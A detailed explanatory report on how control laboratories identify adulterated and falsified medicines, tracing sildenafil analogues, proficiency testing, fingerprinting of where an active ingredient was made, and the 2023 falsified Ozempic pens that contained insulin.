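Retention time alone is weak evidence of identity, since two substances can leave the column at the same time. The ultraviolet spectrum does not always distinguish them, because related molecules often absorb light similarly.

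### Weighing a molecule

Mass spectrometry adds much stronger evidence. A mass spectrometer gives each molecule an electric charge, typically by attaching a proton, and measures the molecule's mass relative to that charge. Laboratories often connect it to the end of a chromatography column to analyse each substance as it emerges.

Sildenafil with one extra proton has a mass of 475.2122. Chemists express the error of a measurement in parts per million (ppm):

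error = (measured mass − theoretical mass) ÷ theoretical mass × 1,000,000

With a tolerance of 5 ppm, the measured mass may differ from 475.2122 by up to 475.2122 × 5 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.0024. The chemist therefore accepts any mass from 475.2098 to 475.2146 as a possible match.

This precision rules out many candidates. If one carbon and four hydrogen atoms replaced one of sildenafil's oxygen atoms, the resulting molecule's mass would still round to 475. Its exact mass would be higher by 0.0364, about fifteen times the tolerance, so a high-resolution instrument would easily distinguish it from sildenafil.

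Exact mass shows which atoms a molecule could contain, but not how they are arranged. Vardenafil, the active ingredient of the approved medicine Levitra, has the formula C23H32N6O4S. According to NCATS, a US government research centre, homosildenafil has the same formula. Homosildenafil is an analogue (a slightly altered version) of sildenafil, and no regulator has approved it. The database SpectraBase lists its exact mass as 488.2206, or 489.2279 with an added proton. Vardenafil has the same mass, so even a more precise instrument could not distinguish the two by mass alone.

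| | Sildenafil | Vardenafil | Homosildenafil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | C22H30N6O4S | C23H32N6O4S | C23H32N6O4S |
| Mass with one proton | 475.2122 | 489.2279 | 489.2279 |
| Prominent fragments | 377, 311, 283, 99 | 312, 299, 169, 99 | 377, 311 and 283 expected |

The fragments in the table are one way to tell similar molecules apart. The chemist breaks the charged molecules by colliding them with gas, then measures the masses of the fragments. The instrument maker Waters reports the fragments for sildenafil and vardenafil. Both molecules produce the fragment at mass 99, so it cannot distinguish them, but the others differ.

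Homosildenafil has the same core as sildenafil and one more carbon atom on a side ring, so it should also produce the fragments that come from the core. Results for a close relative, hydroxyhomosildenafil, support this. *Fast Sex Wellness Products Screening Using a Portable/Field Deployable MS* describes a "herbal" capsule that Italian police seized. Its main component had a mass of 505.2221, within about 1.2 ppm of the theoretical value for hydroxyhomosildenafil, and gave fragments at 377, 311 and 283.

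Retention time can provide a separate check. In the Waters experiment, sildenafil emerged after 8.52 minutes and vardenafil after 8.91. A laboratory with standards of vardenafil and homosildenafil could run both on the same column as the unknown and see which matches, provided the conditions separate the two compounds.

Laboratories normally combine these kinds of evidence. In *Determination of Phosphodiesterase Type-5 Inhibitors (PDE-5) in Dietary Supplements*, chemists confirmed sildenafil and tadalafil from the masses of the whole molecule and at least one fragment. They also calculated the ratio of two signals, because a different substance could produce the same fragments in different proportions.

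Mass spectrometry also cannot detect a substance that does not take up a charge. It can detect a small sugar such as lactose but cannot identify starch or mineral fillers, so it reveals only part of a tablet's recipe. It cannot distinguish molecules that are mirror images of each other, because they have the same mass, and according to WHO's draft, most official test methods cannot distinguish them either.

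### Nuclear magnetic resonance

If fragments and retention times leave doubt about a compound's identity, a laboratory can use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). The chemist puts the sample in a strong magnet and applies radio waves. Hydrogen nuclei respond at slightly different frequencies depending on the atoms around them, so the spectrum helps reveal the molecule's structure.

Vardenafil and homosildenafil have the same mass, and both have a methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogens) on their core. This group is attached to a carbon atom in vardenafil and to a nitrogen atom in homosildenafil, so its hydrogens appear at clearly different places in the spectrum.

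NMR can also find substances that nobody was looking for. *Cross-Analytical Strategies to Tackle "Medicines in Disguise" Presented as Food Supplements*, a review, describes a study in which Vaysse and colleagues used NMR to test 20 "natural" slimming products. Fourteen were adulterated, and thirteen of those contained sibutramine, an appetite suppressant that the EU took off the market in 2010. Five of the thirteen also contained phenolphthalein, a laxative. The chemists could also estimate the doses, because the strength of an NMR signal is proportional to the number of nuclei that produce it. For the same reason, a chemist can measure a new substance against a standard of another compound when no standard of the substance itself is sold.

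The main drawback of NMR is low sensitivity. It needs far more material than mass spectrometry, and signals from sugar and plant extract can hide a trace ingredient. The chemist may have to purify the substance first, which can take days.

### Substances missing from the list

Most routine screening is targeted, meaning that the chemist searches the results for substances on a list. This works well for ordinary medicines, but a manufacturer can defeat it with a small change to the molecule. A laboratory that searches only for sildenafil, at m/z 475.2122, will miss homosildenafil, at m/z 489.2279, although it may have much the same effect.

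Reepmeyer (2006), a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration, already described a growing list of such analogues in herbal supplements. Laboratories can add each one to their searches after someone has identified it, but until they do, the new substance is on sale and nobody is searching for it.

New analogues can be more dangerous than the medicines they imitate, because nobody has tested them in people. *Isolation and identification of an isomeric sildenafil analogue as an adulterant* (Mohd Yusop, Xiao and Fu, 2020) mentions one that blocks the target enzyme ten times as strongly as sildenafil and another that researchers have associated with a death.

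One investigation concerned an instant coffee that a Malaysian online shop sold for sexual performance. The advertisement included a certificate stating that the coffee was free from adulterants such as sildenafil, vardenafil and tadalafil. The certificate may well have been accurate about those three drugs but would still have misled buyers.

The chemists first tested whether an extract of the coffee blocked PDE5, the enzyme that sildenafil blocks, and found that it did. This kind of test doesn't require a list of substances to look for, because any molecule that blocks the enzyme strongly enough will give a signal.

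They then analysed the extract by liquid chromatography and high-resolution mass spectrometry, and found an unidentified substance with a mass of 499.2310. Their library of 95 known PDE5 blockers contained two analogues with that mass, both with the same formula. Four other arrangements of the same atoms were possible.

At the same time, they ran an untargeted search for fragments common to a family of analogues, rather than for whole molecules. They found two, at about 343 and 371, which identified the substance's family. Such a search can find an unlisted analogue if it breaks up the same way as the rest of its family. It could not distinguish between the two candidates here because both produce the same fragments.

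To get enough material for NMR, the chemists extracted a third of a sachet in 85 small portions and isolated 2 mg of pale yellow solid. The solid was too impure for them to count its hydrogen atoms reliably, but the spectrum showed three methyl groups on one ring, which fitted only one of the two candidates. They confirmed the result by buying reference materials for both candidates and separating the two by chromatography. They identified the substance as 3,5-dimethylpiperazinyl-dithiodesmethylcarbodenafil, which, as far as they knew, nobody had reported in instant coffee before.

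Untargeted analysis also has limits. The enzyme test would miss a hidden sedative, and the fragment search would miss a molecule from an unfamiliar family. A chemist can instead examine every peak in the results, but a herbal extract may contain hundreds of natural substances, and someone has to decide which are worth days of work. The laboratory therefore still relies on a guess about what the product is supposed to do.

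### Peptides and proteins

Weight-loss injections have made identification harder. Semaglutide, the active ingredient of Ozempic, is a peptide, a chain of 31 amino acids, with a fatty side chain. Its molecular mass is about 4,114 daltons, nearly nine times that of sildenafil.

A molecule of that size usually picks up several protons in the mass spectrometer. The instrument measures mass divided by charge, so semaglutide with four added protons gives a signal at about 1,029. The chemist has to work out the number of charges before calculating the mass. Two peptides with the same amino acids in a different order have the same mass, so chemists check the order by breaking the chain into pieces, sometimes with an enzyme, and measuring their masses.

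Proteins are larger still and have to fold into the right shape to work. An overheated protein may have the correct sequence but no longer work. The laboratory may therefore have to test a falsified antibody's effect on living cells as well as its chemistry.

A vial for injection can contain the right peptide in the right amount and still be dangerous because of bacteria or the toxins they leave behind. Identity tests do not detect these. Checking for them takes separate tests that use up more of the sample, which is a problem if the police have found only one vial. WHO's draft mentions a portable device for detecting microbes in injections, but it is not yet on sale.

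The network is still spreading these skills. Miquel lists a three-day course on peptides and proteins, held in Brussels in May 2025 with seven participants, and another in Lisbon on testing antibodies with cells. The network has also written a separate aide-memoire on falsified antibodies.

### The blind tests

Identification can go wrong in many ways, so police and courts need some evidence that the laboratories usually get it right. To test them, the EDQM has sent out blind samples since 2007 in a programme called Suspicious Unknown Products. Every participating laboratory gets the same sample and has to identify the active ingredient and, where possible, measure how much is present.

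By spring 2025 the EDQM had completed 14 rounds of accuracy tests, usually with 25 to 30 laboratories each. The samples are ordinary medicines, pure active ingredients or real illegal products. In the 2025 round, according to the Danish Medicines Agency, 28 laboratories each received a vial with four tablets and chose their own methods. The Danish laboratory used a targeted search with liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry, and correctly identified the antibiotic doxycycline. It then measured the amount of doxycycline with an ultraviolet detector and came within 10% of the consensus value.

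The EDQM does not appear to have published how the other 27 laboratories did, or the success rate for any earlier round. Its 2023 annual report gives the number of laboratories that took part that year, 29, but not how many identified the sample, and Miquel's overview gives no results either. Reports of past failures are also hard to find. Laboratories may be more willing to take part and admit mistakes if their results stay private, but the EDQM could publish the total number of successes in each round without naming any laboratory. Without that total, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 28 laboratories succeeded in 2025.

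Doxycycline was also fairly easy to find with a list-based search, because it is a common antibiotic that laboratories can buy as a reference standard. Denmark's success is good evidence that its routine screen works for known medicines, but little evidence of how the screen would perform on a substance like the one in the Malaysian coffee.

### Scoring a measurement

An identification is right or wrong, but a measurement can be slightly off. The EDQM runs a separate proficiency testing scheme for ordinary laboratory methods, with ten studies in 2023. Organisers of such schemes usually score each result like this:

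z = (result − assigned value) ÷ standard deviation

The assigned value is the best estimate of the right answer, and the standard deviation is the scatter the organisers consider acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one beyond 3 in either direction is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is a warning.

If the assigned value for a tablet is 100 mg and the standard deviation is 4 mg, a laboratory that reports 106 mg scores 1.5 and passes. One that reports 109 mg scores 2.25 and gets a warning, though 109 mg would be within a 10% limit like the one in the doxycycline round. Whether a laboratory passes therefore depends partly on how strict the organisers are.

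The assigned value can also be wrong. Organisers often take it from the participants' own results, as with the consensus value for doxycycline. If most laboratories fail to dissolve all of the medicine, the consensus will be too low, and a laboratory that measures correctly will get a bad score.

Denmark reported satisfactory results in all six numbered proficiency studies it listed for 2025. In a separate comparison on particle contamination, its first result fell outside the limits, and it obtained an acceptable result only after investigating the cause. Such tests are meant to reveal problems like this, and this is one of the few failures that members of the network have made public.

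### What an announced test cannot show

The laboratories know that the blind sample is a test, though not what it contains. A manager can give it to the most experienced chemist and allow a week for the analysis, while a capsule that arrives from customs on a busy Friday may get less attention. The results therefore show how accurate a laboratory can be, and its routine work may be less accurate.

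Participants also know that every test sample contains an active ingredient. Such a test cannot measure how often laboratories report a medicine that is not there. Laboratories must avoid this error in routine work, where many samples, like the 24 Danish sleep supplements, contain no active ingredient.

Testing one sample per round also shows little about any single laboratory. A laboratory that misidentifies one unknown product in ten would still have a 23% chance (0.9¹⁴) of getting all 14 rounds of the programme right, so a perfect record would not rule out an error rate that should concern a court.

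The EDQM could learn more by disguising some test samples as real cases. A customs officer could submit a prepared capsule with the usual forms, and the laboratory would treat it like any other case. Some of the capsules should contain only plant powder. Someone outside the laboratory would have to keep track of the capsules so that their results did not end up in Know-X or set off a public warning.

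## Chemical comparison of where an ingredient was made

A laboratory can identify an active ingredient and measure the dose accurately without learning which factory made the ingredient. Suppose the maker of the 10 mg blood-pressure tablet has approval to buy its active ingredient from a plant in Spain. A trader instead supplies the same substance from a plant that no regulator has inspected, with forged papers that name the Spanish plant. The tablets still pass testing because each contains 10 mg and every listed impurity is within its limit.

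The source matters because the approval rests on evidence about a particular way of making the ingredient. EUPATI's *European Pharmacopoeia quality standards for medicines*, written for patients, explains that the maker should describe the full chemical synthesis and list actual and possible impurities. The EDQM grants a certificate if the maker shows that the Pharmacopoeia's tests control the quality of its substance, and regulators accept the certificate as sufficient evidence of this. Another plant's process, like an undeclared change of solvent, may leave an impurity that these tests don't cover.

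According to Becht, Schollmayer and colleagues (2021) in *Tracing the origin of paracetamol tablets*, forgers can copy packaging down to the last detail, and some forged holograms look more trustworthy than the originals. The European network has therefore looked for traces of the manufacturing process in the ingredient itself.

### How a fingerprint study works

The EDQM uses "fingerprint" to mean an analytical profile that includes a substance's physical and chemical properties. This profile is broader than the Pharmacopoeia's tests, which cover only some distinct properties (Acevska, 2022, *OMCL testing and the API working group*). Chemists can compare a batch's fingerprint with those of other batches from the supposed manufacturer.

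The laboratories first collect samples from known makers and measure each one with several techniques. The table below gives invented levels of three impurities in six samples of one ingredient. All six samples pass because every level is within the 0.15% limit for each impurity.

| Maker and sample (invented) | Impurity A | Impurity B | Impurity C | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
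| X1 | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 4.9 | −1 |
| X2 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.03% | 4.9 | −3 |
| Y1 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.05% | −4.9 | −1 |
| Y2 | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.03% | −4.9 | −3 |
| Z1 | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0 | 4 |
| Z2 | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0 | 4 |

The last two columns come from principal component analysis, which replaces many measurements with a few that keep most of the differences between samples. It looks for the combination of measurements along which the samples vary most, then for the next such combination at right angles to it. Here, impurities A and B tend to rise and fall together, so a single number can stand in for most of what they show. With levels in hundredths of a percent, and 8, 7 and 6 as the averages of A, B and C, the calculation gives:

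first component = 0.71 × (A − 8) + 0.71 × (B − 7)

second component = C − 6

The first component accounts for 63% of the variation (the sum of the squared distances from the averages) and the second for 33%, so a two-dimensional plot of the six samples leaves out only 4% of the variation.

The next step is clustering. In hierarchical clustering, a computer joins the two closest samples, then the next closest, and so on until all the samples are in one group. On this map the two Z samples coincide, the X samples are 2 units apart and so are the Y samples, while samples from different makers are at least 7 units apart. The computer isn't given the makers' names, so if its groups match the makers, their products differ chemically.

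Suppose a powder arrives with papers from maker X and contains 0.05% of A, 0.04% of B and 0.04% of C. It is within every limit, but its position on the map is (−4.2, −2), right beside maker Y's samples, which gives the chemist a reason to question the papers.

The map can also mislead. A powder with 0.13% of A, 0.02% of B and 0.10% of C would land exactly on maker Z's samples, although its impurities are quite different, because the difference lies in the 4% that the map left out. A careful chemist therefore also checks how far a new sample lies from the map's surface.

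Real studies have far more than three measurements, since one spectrum can supply hundreds. Chemists can analyse the results of each technique separately or combine them, which is called data fusion. Before combining them, they have to put the measurements on a comparable scale, or the technique with the largest numbers will dominate. Kemsley warns in *Multivariate analysis in analytical chemistry* that incorrect use of these methods can produce nonsense.

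### Omeprazole, sildenafil and tadalafil

The network has published three of these studies in scientific journals. *European fingerprint study on omeprazole drug substances using a multi analytical approach* (Rebiere, Grange and colleagues, 2022) covers omeprazole, a stomach-acid medicine, which seven laboratories tested. The other two cover medicines for erectile dysfunction. *GEONs API fingerprint project* (Courselle, Raimondo and colleagues, 2022) covers sildenafil citrate, and *Clustering of Tadalafil API Samples According to their Manufacturer* (Raimondo, Borioni and colleagues, 2023) covers tadalafil.

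Gas chromatography separates substances as vapours, which makes it suitable for analysing leftover solvents. X-ray diffraction records how a powder scatters X-rays, which depends on how its molecules pack into crystals.

| | Omeprazole | Sildenafil citrate | Tadalafil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 28 | 79 | 46 |
| Manufacturers | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| Average samples per manufacturer | 2.5 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
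| Impurities | Tried | Tried | **Selected** |
| Residual solvents | Tried | **Selected** | **Selected** |
| Proton NMR | **Selected** | **Selected** | **Selected** |
| X-ray diffraction | **Selected** | **Selected** | Tried |
| Other techniques tried | Near-infrared | Mid-infrared, Raman | Mass spectrometry |
| Manufacturers told apart | 9 | 14 | 13 |

A technique marked "Tried" did not necessarily fail. The chemists wanted the smallest set of tests that would distinguish the makers, and a technique could separate some makers yet add nothing to the other tests. But it is telling that none of the studies selected infrared or Raman spectroscopy, the quick field methods. These spectra mostly reflect the main molecule, which is the same whoever makes it, while solvents and impurities depend more on how it was made.

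The omeprazole result is the weakest of the three. NMR and X-ray diffraction separated nine of the eleven manufacturers, but the samples included both omeprazole and its magnesium salt. Telling a salt from its parent substance is easier than telling apart two manufacturers' versions of the same substance, so this difference may account for some of the separation. The other two manufacturers may use similar processes.

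The evidence for sildenafil is better because there were more samples from each manufacturer. Even so, there are 20 ways to choose three techniques from six, and the set that works best on one collection of samples may do less well on another. With only two or three samples from a manufacturer, chemists also know little about how much its batches normally vary. A harder test would be to give the laboratories new, unlabelled samples from the same manufacturers and count how many they matched to the right manufacturer.

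Courselle and colleagues propose using the three selected techniques on future suspect samples of sildenafil citrate. If a sample's documents name a manufacturer in the collection, the laboratory can limit itself to the test that distinguishes that manufacturer. If the sample matches no manufacturer in the collection, the laboratory has to investigate its identity and origin further. Raimondo and colleagues propose the same approach for tadalafil. Miquel lists the studies but mentions no case in which a fingerprint has exposed a false source.

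### Tracing with isotopes

Research groups outside the network have tried to go further and find out where in the world a product came from. One approach uses stable isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in mass and do not decay. About 1.07% of carbon is the heavier carbon-13, but the exact share varies. Chemists compare the ratio R of heavy to light atoms in a sample with that of an international standard, and express the difference in parts per thousand:

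δ = (R of sample ÷ R of standard − 1) × 1,000

*Stable isotope ratio analysis* (Roncone, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives carbon values between −8 and −16 for maize and sugar cane, and between −22 and −33 for plants such as sugar beet. The two groups differ because they take up carbon dioxide in different ways. Hydrogen and oxygen values depend on the local water, so starch, cellulose and lactose may retain some trace of where a plant grew or an animal drank.

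The review describes several small studies. In one, researchers used isotopes to match all 34 lactose samples to the correct one of seven manufacturers. Another divided ibuprofen from 28 products and four samples of the pure ingredient into five groups by manufacturer. The researchers could only guess how the ibuprofen in each group was made, because the producers would not disclose their methods. A study of naproxen from six manufacturers found fairly distinct clusters but no evidence of geographical origin.

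Another study of 20 samples covering four active ingredients concluded that an isotope profile is so specific that a forger could hardly reproduce it. About five samples per ingredient is a small basis for such a strong claim.

The geographic origin of synthetic ingredients is difficult to trace because chemical reactions change their isotope ratios. A mineral filler can be more informative. Investigators of falsified malaria tablets in Southeast Asia found calcite with isotope values typical of a kind mined in southern China. Pollen in the tablets also suggested that they came from the border region, and the evidence led to a criminal investigation and an arrest.

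### Tracing with microbial DNA

Tablets also pick up DNA from bacteria, fungi and plants around them. Perez-Mon, Roncone and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmabiome analyses in tandem with chemometrics can help trace the provenance*, tested whether this DNA could reveal where a tablet was pressed. They made tablets with no active ingredient at laboratories in Huddersfield, England, and Bangkok, Thailand, splitting each batch of cellulose, starch and lubricant in half between the sites. To imitate different kinds of forger, they made some tablets with the windows closed, some with them open, and some with tap water.

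The DNA model used 21 tablets, 12 from England and nine from Thailand. The researchers predicted each tablet's origin using a model built from the other 20. They report an accuracy of 83%, whereas guessing "England" every time would give 57%. A second model, which used chemical signals from a mass spectrometer, was right every time.

Both scores are probably too high. The researchers picked the most distinctive DNA sequences and chemical signals using all the tablets in the model, including the ones later used to test it. The chemical model also used about three readings per tablet. If the researchers left out one reading at a time, its training data included other readings of the same tablet.

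In a fairer test, the researchers made one batch in England with tap water from Bangkok and kept it out of both models until the end. Both models assigned it to England. The DNA in the wet tablets from England resembled DNA from the laboratory's dust more than DNA from the water, so using water from elsewhere might not hide the location of a forger's workshop.

The chemical differences are harder to interpret because the Thai laboratory used an automatic tablet press and the English one used a manual press. The model may therefore have separated the tablets by type of press rather than by where they were made.

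Isotopes did not separate the two sites because the result reflected the recipe, which was the same at both. The dry tablets contained 84% cellulose, with a carbon value of −25.0, and 15.5% starch, with a value of −11.2. A rough calculation that ignores the lubricant gives a tablet value of about 0.84 × (−25.0) + 0.155 × (−11.2) = −22.7. With the windows closed, the researchers measured −22.5 in Thailand and −22.7 in England, a difference smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

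The researchers also tried to locate the workshops without reference tablets, by looking up where the species identified from the DNA live. The plant DNA more common in the English tablets pointed mainly to western Australia. The method looks promising for choosing between two known workshops, but it cannot yet locate an unknown one.

### What a match or a mismatch proves

All these methods depend on samples of known origin. The network's sildenafil collection covers 14 manufacturers, and a powder from a fifteenth may match none of them or resemble one by chance. Perez-Mon and colleagues acknowledge that reference samples from clandestine workshops are largely lacking.

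Collections also go out of date. If an approved maker changes its solvent with the regulator's permission, its ingredient may no longer match its old samples. Ingredients from two plants that use the same process may be indistinguishable, even though a regulator has inspected only one of the plants. In either case, someone has to check the records, as in authenticity testing.

A mismatch therefore justifies an inspection but does not prove fraud. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 samples come from an undeclared source. If the test flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag about 59 samples, but only nine or ten of them will be from an undeclared source. Inspecting all 59 might be worthwhile, but prosecuting on the test result alone would be unjust.

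Roncone and colleagues warn that publishing details of new forensic techniques could help criminals avoid detection. For example, a supplier that knows laboratories look for leftover solvents could dry its powder for longer. Matching another maker's crystals and impurities as well would be harder.

The EDQM says that the network began discussing a new direction for future fingerprint studies in 2023, but does not say why. One plausible reason is the amount of work needed to cover many ingredients. Each study deals with a single ingredient, and the best set of techniques differed between sildenafil and tadalafil, so the chemists cannot simply reuse the previous method. Acevska also says that the network tests active ingredients much less than finished products, which limits the opportunities to use a collection. The studies have continued, however. By spring 2025 the network had finished five,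 by Miquel's count, and a sixth was under way.

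## The falsified Ozempic pens of 2023

Ozempic is a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes, made by the Danish company Novo Nordisk. Its active ingredient, semaglutide, also suppresses appetite, and by the summer of 2023 so many people wanted it for weight loss that diabetics struggled to get it. On 28 July BASG, Austria's medicines regulator, added all three strengths to its lists of medicines in short supply and medicines banned from export, according to BASG's *Warnung vor gefälschtem Ozempic® in Österreich* (2023). Within weeks, licensed wholesalers were trading falsified packs of Ozempic that contained insulin.

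### From the first warning to the laboratory result

In early September 2023, a company near Lörrach, in south-western Germany, delivered 199 packs to a distributor in Britain. It had bought them from an Austrian wholesaler. Someone in Britain recognised the packs as fakes, according to the prosecutors' account in *Ozempic-Fälschung*, an article on PTA IN LOVE, a German news site for pharmacy staff.

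The German case became public on 5 October, when Regierungspräsidium Freiburg (2023), the regional authority that supervises medicines, issued a warning. Its inspectors had visited premises with the police, seized stock and informed the prosecutors. The authority said the fake pens were easy to tell from real ones and expected laboratory results within days.

Austria followed on 12 October with BASG's *Warning about counterfeit medicinal product Ozempic®* (2023), which reported no sign that the fakes had reached Austrian patients. BASG thought the forgers probably meant to export them outside the EU, which fits the delivery to Britain. It also warned that the carton was difficult or impossible to tell from a genuine one by eye.

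On 18 October EMA (2023) alerted the EU to fake Ozempic pens at wholesalers in the EU and the UK. The pens had German labels and came from wholesalers in Austria and Germany. On the same day the British regulator, the MHRA, published *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023). The agency had accounted for all the affected pens, and none had gone to British patients. Neither EMA nor the MHRA knew of anyone who had been harmed.

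But a day later, BASG's *Warning of counterfeit Ozempic®* (2023) described a patient who needed hospital treatment for low blood sugar and a seizure after using a suspected fake. By 23 October there were several such patients. BASG took the symptoms as a sign that the pens contained insulin, more than two weeks before any laboratory result became public.

On 7 November the Freiburg authority updated its warning to say that the control laboratory in Karlsruhe had found insulin. The laboratory published its own account on 22 November. On 5 December EDQM, which coordinates the network, drew attention to the finding in a short notice, *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches* (2023).

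### What the Karlsruhe laboratory did

The Karlsruhe laboratory began its authenticity testing with the pens' appearance. The fake pens were a darker blue, the dose window was clear where Ozempic has a grey surround, and the dose ring slid out of the pen when turned. They closely resembled the Apidra SoloStar, a pen that contains the fast-acting insulin glulisine. CVUA Karlsruhe's *Ozempic®* explains that this resemblance led to the suspicion that someone had relabelled insulin pens.

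The chemists then ran liquid chromatography with high-resolution mass spectrometry on two suspect pens, genuine Ozempic and genuine Apidra. They identified each substance by when it left the column, its exact mass, and its isotope distribution. Molecules this large usually contain a few atoms of heavier isotopes, so the instrument records a cluster of signals whose shape depends on how many atoms of each element the molecule contains. Insulin glulisine weighs about 5,800 daltons and semaglutide about 4,100, so they are hard to confuse. The suspect pens contained insulin glulisine and no semaglutide.

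This result identified the active ingredient but not its source. A forger could have bought insulin in bulk and filled empty pens with it. NMR helped investigate the source because it also detects the other ingredients in the liquid.

| Ingredient | Genuine Ozempic | Genuine Apidra | Suspect pens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | Yes | No | No |
| Insulin glulisine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phenol and propylene glycol | Yes | No | No |
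| Cresol and trometamol | No | Yes | Yes, in similar amounts to Apidra |

The match with Apidra's recipe, together with the shape of the pen, is strong evidence that someone relabelled finished Apidra pens. A forger who mixed the solution from scratch would have had to copy that recipe, including the amounts of its stabilisers, for no obvious reason. The evidence does not show who relabelled the pens or where they got them. The laboratory also reported no figure for the dose of insulin and no test for bacteria.

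If the pens were relabelled Apidra, the liquid inside was a properly made, authorised medicine that might have met every limit in Apidra's specification. The danger would then have come only from the false label.

The pen's design may have increased the danger. In a safety letter of 2 November, BASG (2023) described a fake with a scale from 0 to 80, which on an insulin pen counts units of insulin. Users of the genuine 1 mg pen turn the dial until it stops. Someone who did the same with the fake could have injected 80 units of fast-acting insulin, a very dangerous amount for a person without diabetes. No published account gives the amount the patients injected.

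### What the code on the pack could show

The forged packs also had to get past the EU's pack-verification system. The company labels each pack with a square barcode that contains a product code, the batch number, the expiry date and a serial number unique to that pack. It also uploads this information to a database. A pharmacist scans the code before handing over the pack, and the database marks the serial number as inactive. Scanning a second pack with the same number later triggers an alarm. A wholesaler can also check a serial number without making it inactive.

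German pharmacies have had to use the system, known in Germany as securPharm, since 9 February 2019. *securPharm* (2024), a guide from ABDA, the federation of German pharmacists' associations, describes it as a preventive measure. Fakes had been very rare in the legal supply chain, but convincing copies were widely available outside it.

The fake Ozempic packs carried batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs. According to EMA, a scan showed that the serial numbers were inactive, which alerted the operators to a possible falsification. EMA's alert does not include the date or place of the scan, who did it, or why the numbers were inactive. A pharmacist might already have dispensed the genuine pack, for example, or a wholesaler might have signed it out for export.

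It is therefore unclear whether the scan exposed the fakes or someone noticed them by eye first. The prosecutors say the fakes were discovered in Britain, but Great Britain left the EU system at the end of 2020, so its wholesalers could not have checked the code in the usual way. The British buyer may have noticed that the pens looked strange, and someone in Germany or Austria may then have scanned the code and confirmed the suspicion.

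The system did not stop the packs from passing through two companies. EU rules generally require a wholesaler to check packs it buys from another wholesaler, unless the authorisation holder has appointed the seller as its distributor. The German and Austrian authorities declared that the wholesalers involved had broken the rules on good distribution practice, including the security measures. EMA does not say which measures they neglected. If nobody scanned the packs, that would explain how they reached Britain.

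A scan shows whether a serial number exists and whether someone has already used it. How well this detects copied codes depends on how many numbers the forger has copied. Heilpraxisnet reports that the German federal regulator BfArM published a single serial number for the forged packs from batch MP5E511, so many cartons may have shared it. If all 199 did and the number was still active, the first pack a pharmacist dispensed would pass and the other 198 would set off alarms. A forger could instead photograph 199 genuine packs and give each copy a different serial number. Each copy would then pass if a pharmacist dispensed it before the genuine pack with the same number, and the genuine pack would later set off the alarm.

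Genuine packs can also trigger an alarm, because pharmacists sometimes scan out the same pack twice by mistake. ABDA's guide has several entries on how to deal with this.

The scan also covers only the carton, and MHRA noted that the packaging appeared to be authentic. If someone had swapped the pens in a genuine carton and resealed it, the number could still have been active, and someone would have had to notice the broken seal or look at the pen. In this case the pen looked wrong, so a pharmacist who opened the box could have caught the fake without a laboratory test. If the forgers had filled a good copy of the Ozempic pen with insulin, only chemical analysis could have detected the switch before somebody used it.

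### The wholesalers and the Austrian doctor

The pens that put people in hospital may have been different from those found at the wholesalers. Austrian police said that the patients had obtained theirs from a doctor in Austria, according to PTA IN LOVE's *Österreich*. One patient, a 31-year-old woman from Salzburg who did not have diabetes, spent a night in hospital. Her lawyers said that a cosmetic surgeon had supplied her with Ozempic three times that year, and that the fourth pen was apparently a fake.

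In 2024 two entrepreneurs went on trial in the Austrian town of Steyr for supplying fake pens to a plastic surgeon. The International's *Two People on Trial for Supplying Fake Weight-Loss Injections* reports the charges, but was published before the court reached a verdict. The surgeon's 225 pens would have cost about €46,000 at €205 each.

| | Wholesale route | Doctor's route |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 199 packs | 225 pens, according to the charges |
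| Time | Early September 2023 | Early to mid-September 2023, according to the charges |
| Supplier | An Austrian wholesaler, then a German one | Two entrepreneurs, using a German supplier with no authorisation to sell medicines, according to the charges |
| Buyer | A distributor in Britain | A plastic surgeon in Austria |
| Contents | Insulin glulisine, according to the Karlsruhe laboratory | Insulin, according to the charges |
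| Batch | MP5E511 | One batch, which the police did not name |
| Known harm | None | Three women, according to the charges |

The Karlsruhe result concerns the wholesale route. PTA IN LOVE's *Gefälschtes Ozempic* reports that BfArM linked it to a particular serial number in batch MP5E511. A World Health Organization alert, reproduced by Lebanon's Ministry of Public Health, lists the same batch number for the fakes found in the UK.

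It is not publicly known whether the doctor's pens came from that batch. Both groups of pens date from September and involved a German supplier, and the Austrian police described the same dark blue pen with a clear window. One person could have relabelled a stock of Apidra pens and sold them to both sets of buyers, but two forgers who started with the same brand of insulin pen would have produced fakes that looked just as similar. The authorities could help answer the question by publishing the batch number from the patients' packs, although a match would not be conclusive because two forgers can copy the same genuine pack.

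Better enforcement could have kept the fakes out of the wholesale route, because the wholesalers had access to the verification system and a legal duty to use it. The doctor's pens, however, probably never passed through a pharmacy. Patients who received them directly from the surgeon had no scanner to check them, so their first warning came from their own symptoms.

In October, EMA and BASG both stressed that they had no evidence of legal pharmacies dispensing the fakes. The safety letter of 2 November covered reports to Novo Nordisk from several countries and more than one type of fake. Most of the products had not come from authorised pharmacies, but a few cases had involved authorised pharmacies, including some in the EU. The letter's summary does not link those cases to either group of pens in the table.

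### What one case can prove

The Karlsruhe analysis proves that someone substituted insulin for semaglutide, and the paperwork shows that the falsified pens could pass between licensed wholesalers. One confirmed batch is enough to show that the barcode does not make this impossible in practice, though a regulator might have argued otherwise before this case.

These tests are not enough to estimate how often pens are falsified, because the inspectors picked pens that already looked suspicious. No one knows how many fakes went unnoticed. Insulin is easy to notice as a substitute because it can make a user collapse within hours. If the pens had contained salt water instead, patients would have lost no weight and perhaps blamed the medicine.

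In October 2023, BfArM asked pharmacies to open every pack of Ozempic and check the pen before dispensing it. It withdrew the request in 2024 because nobody had found another fake, according to PTA IN LOVE's follow-up *Ozempic-Fälschung*. Checking every pack is far more thorough than sampling, so this result is good evidence that few pens of this kind remained in German pharmacies. But the article doesn't give the number of packs opened, and pharmacists would have missed a more convincing copy because they were looking for a dark blue pen.

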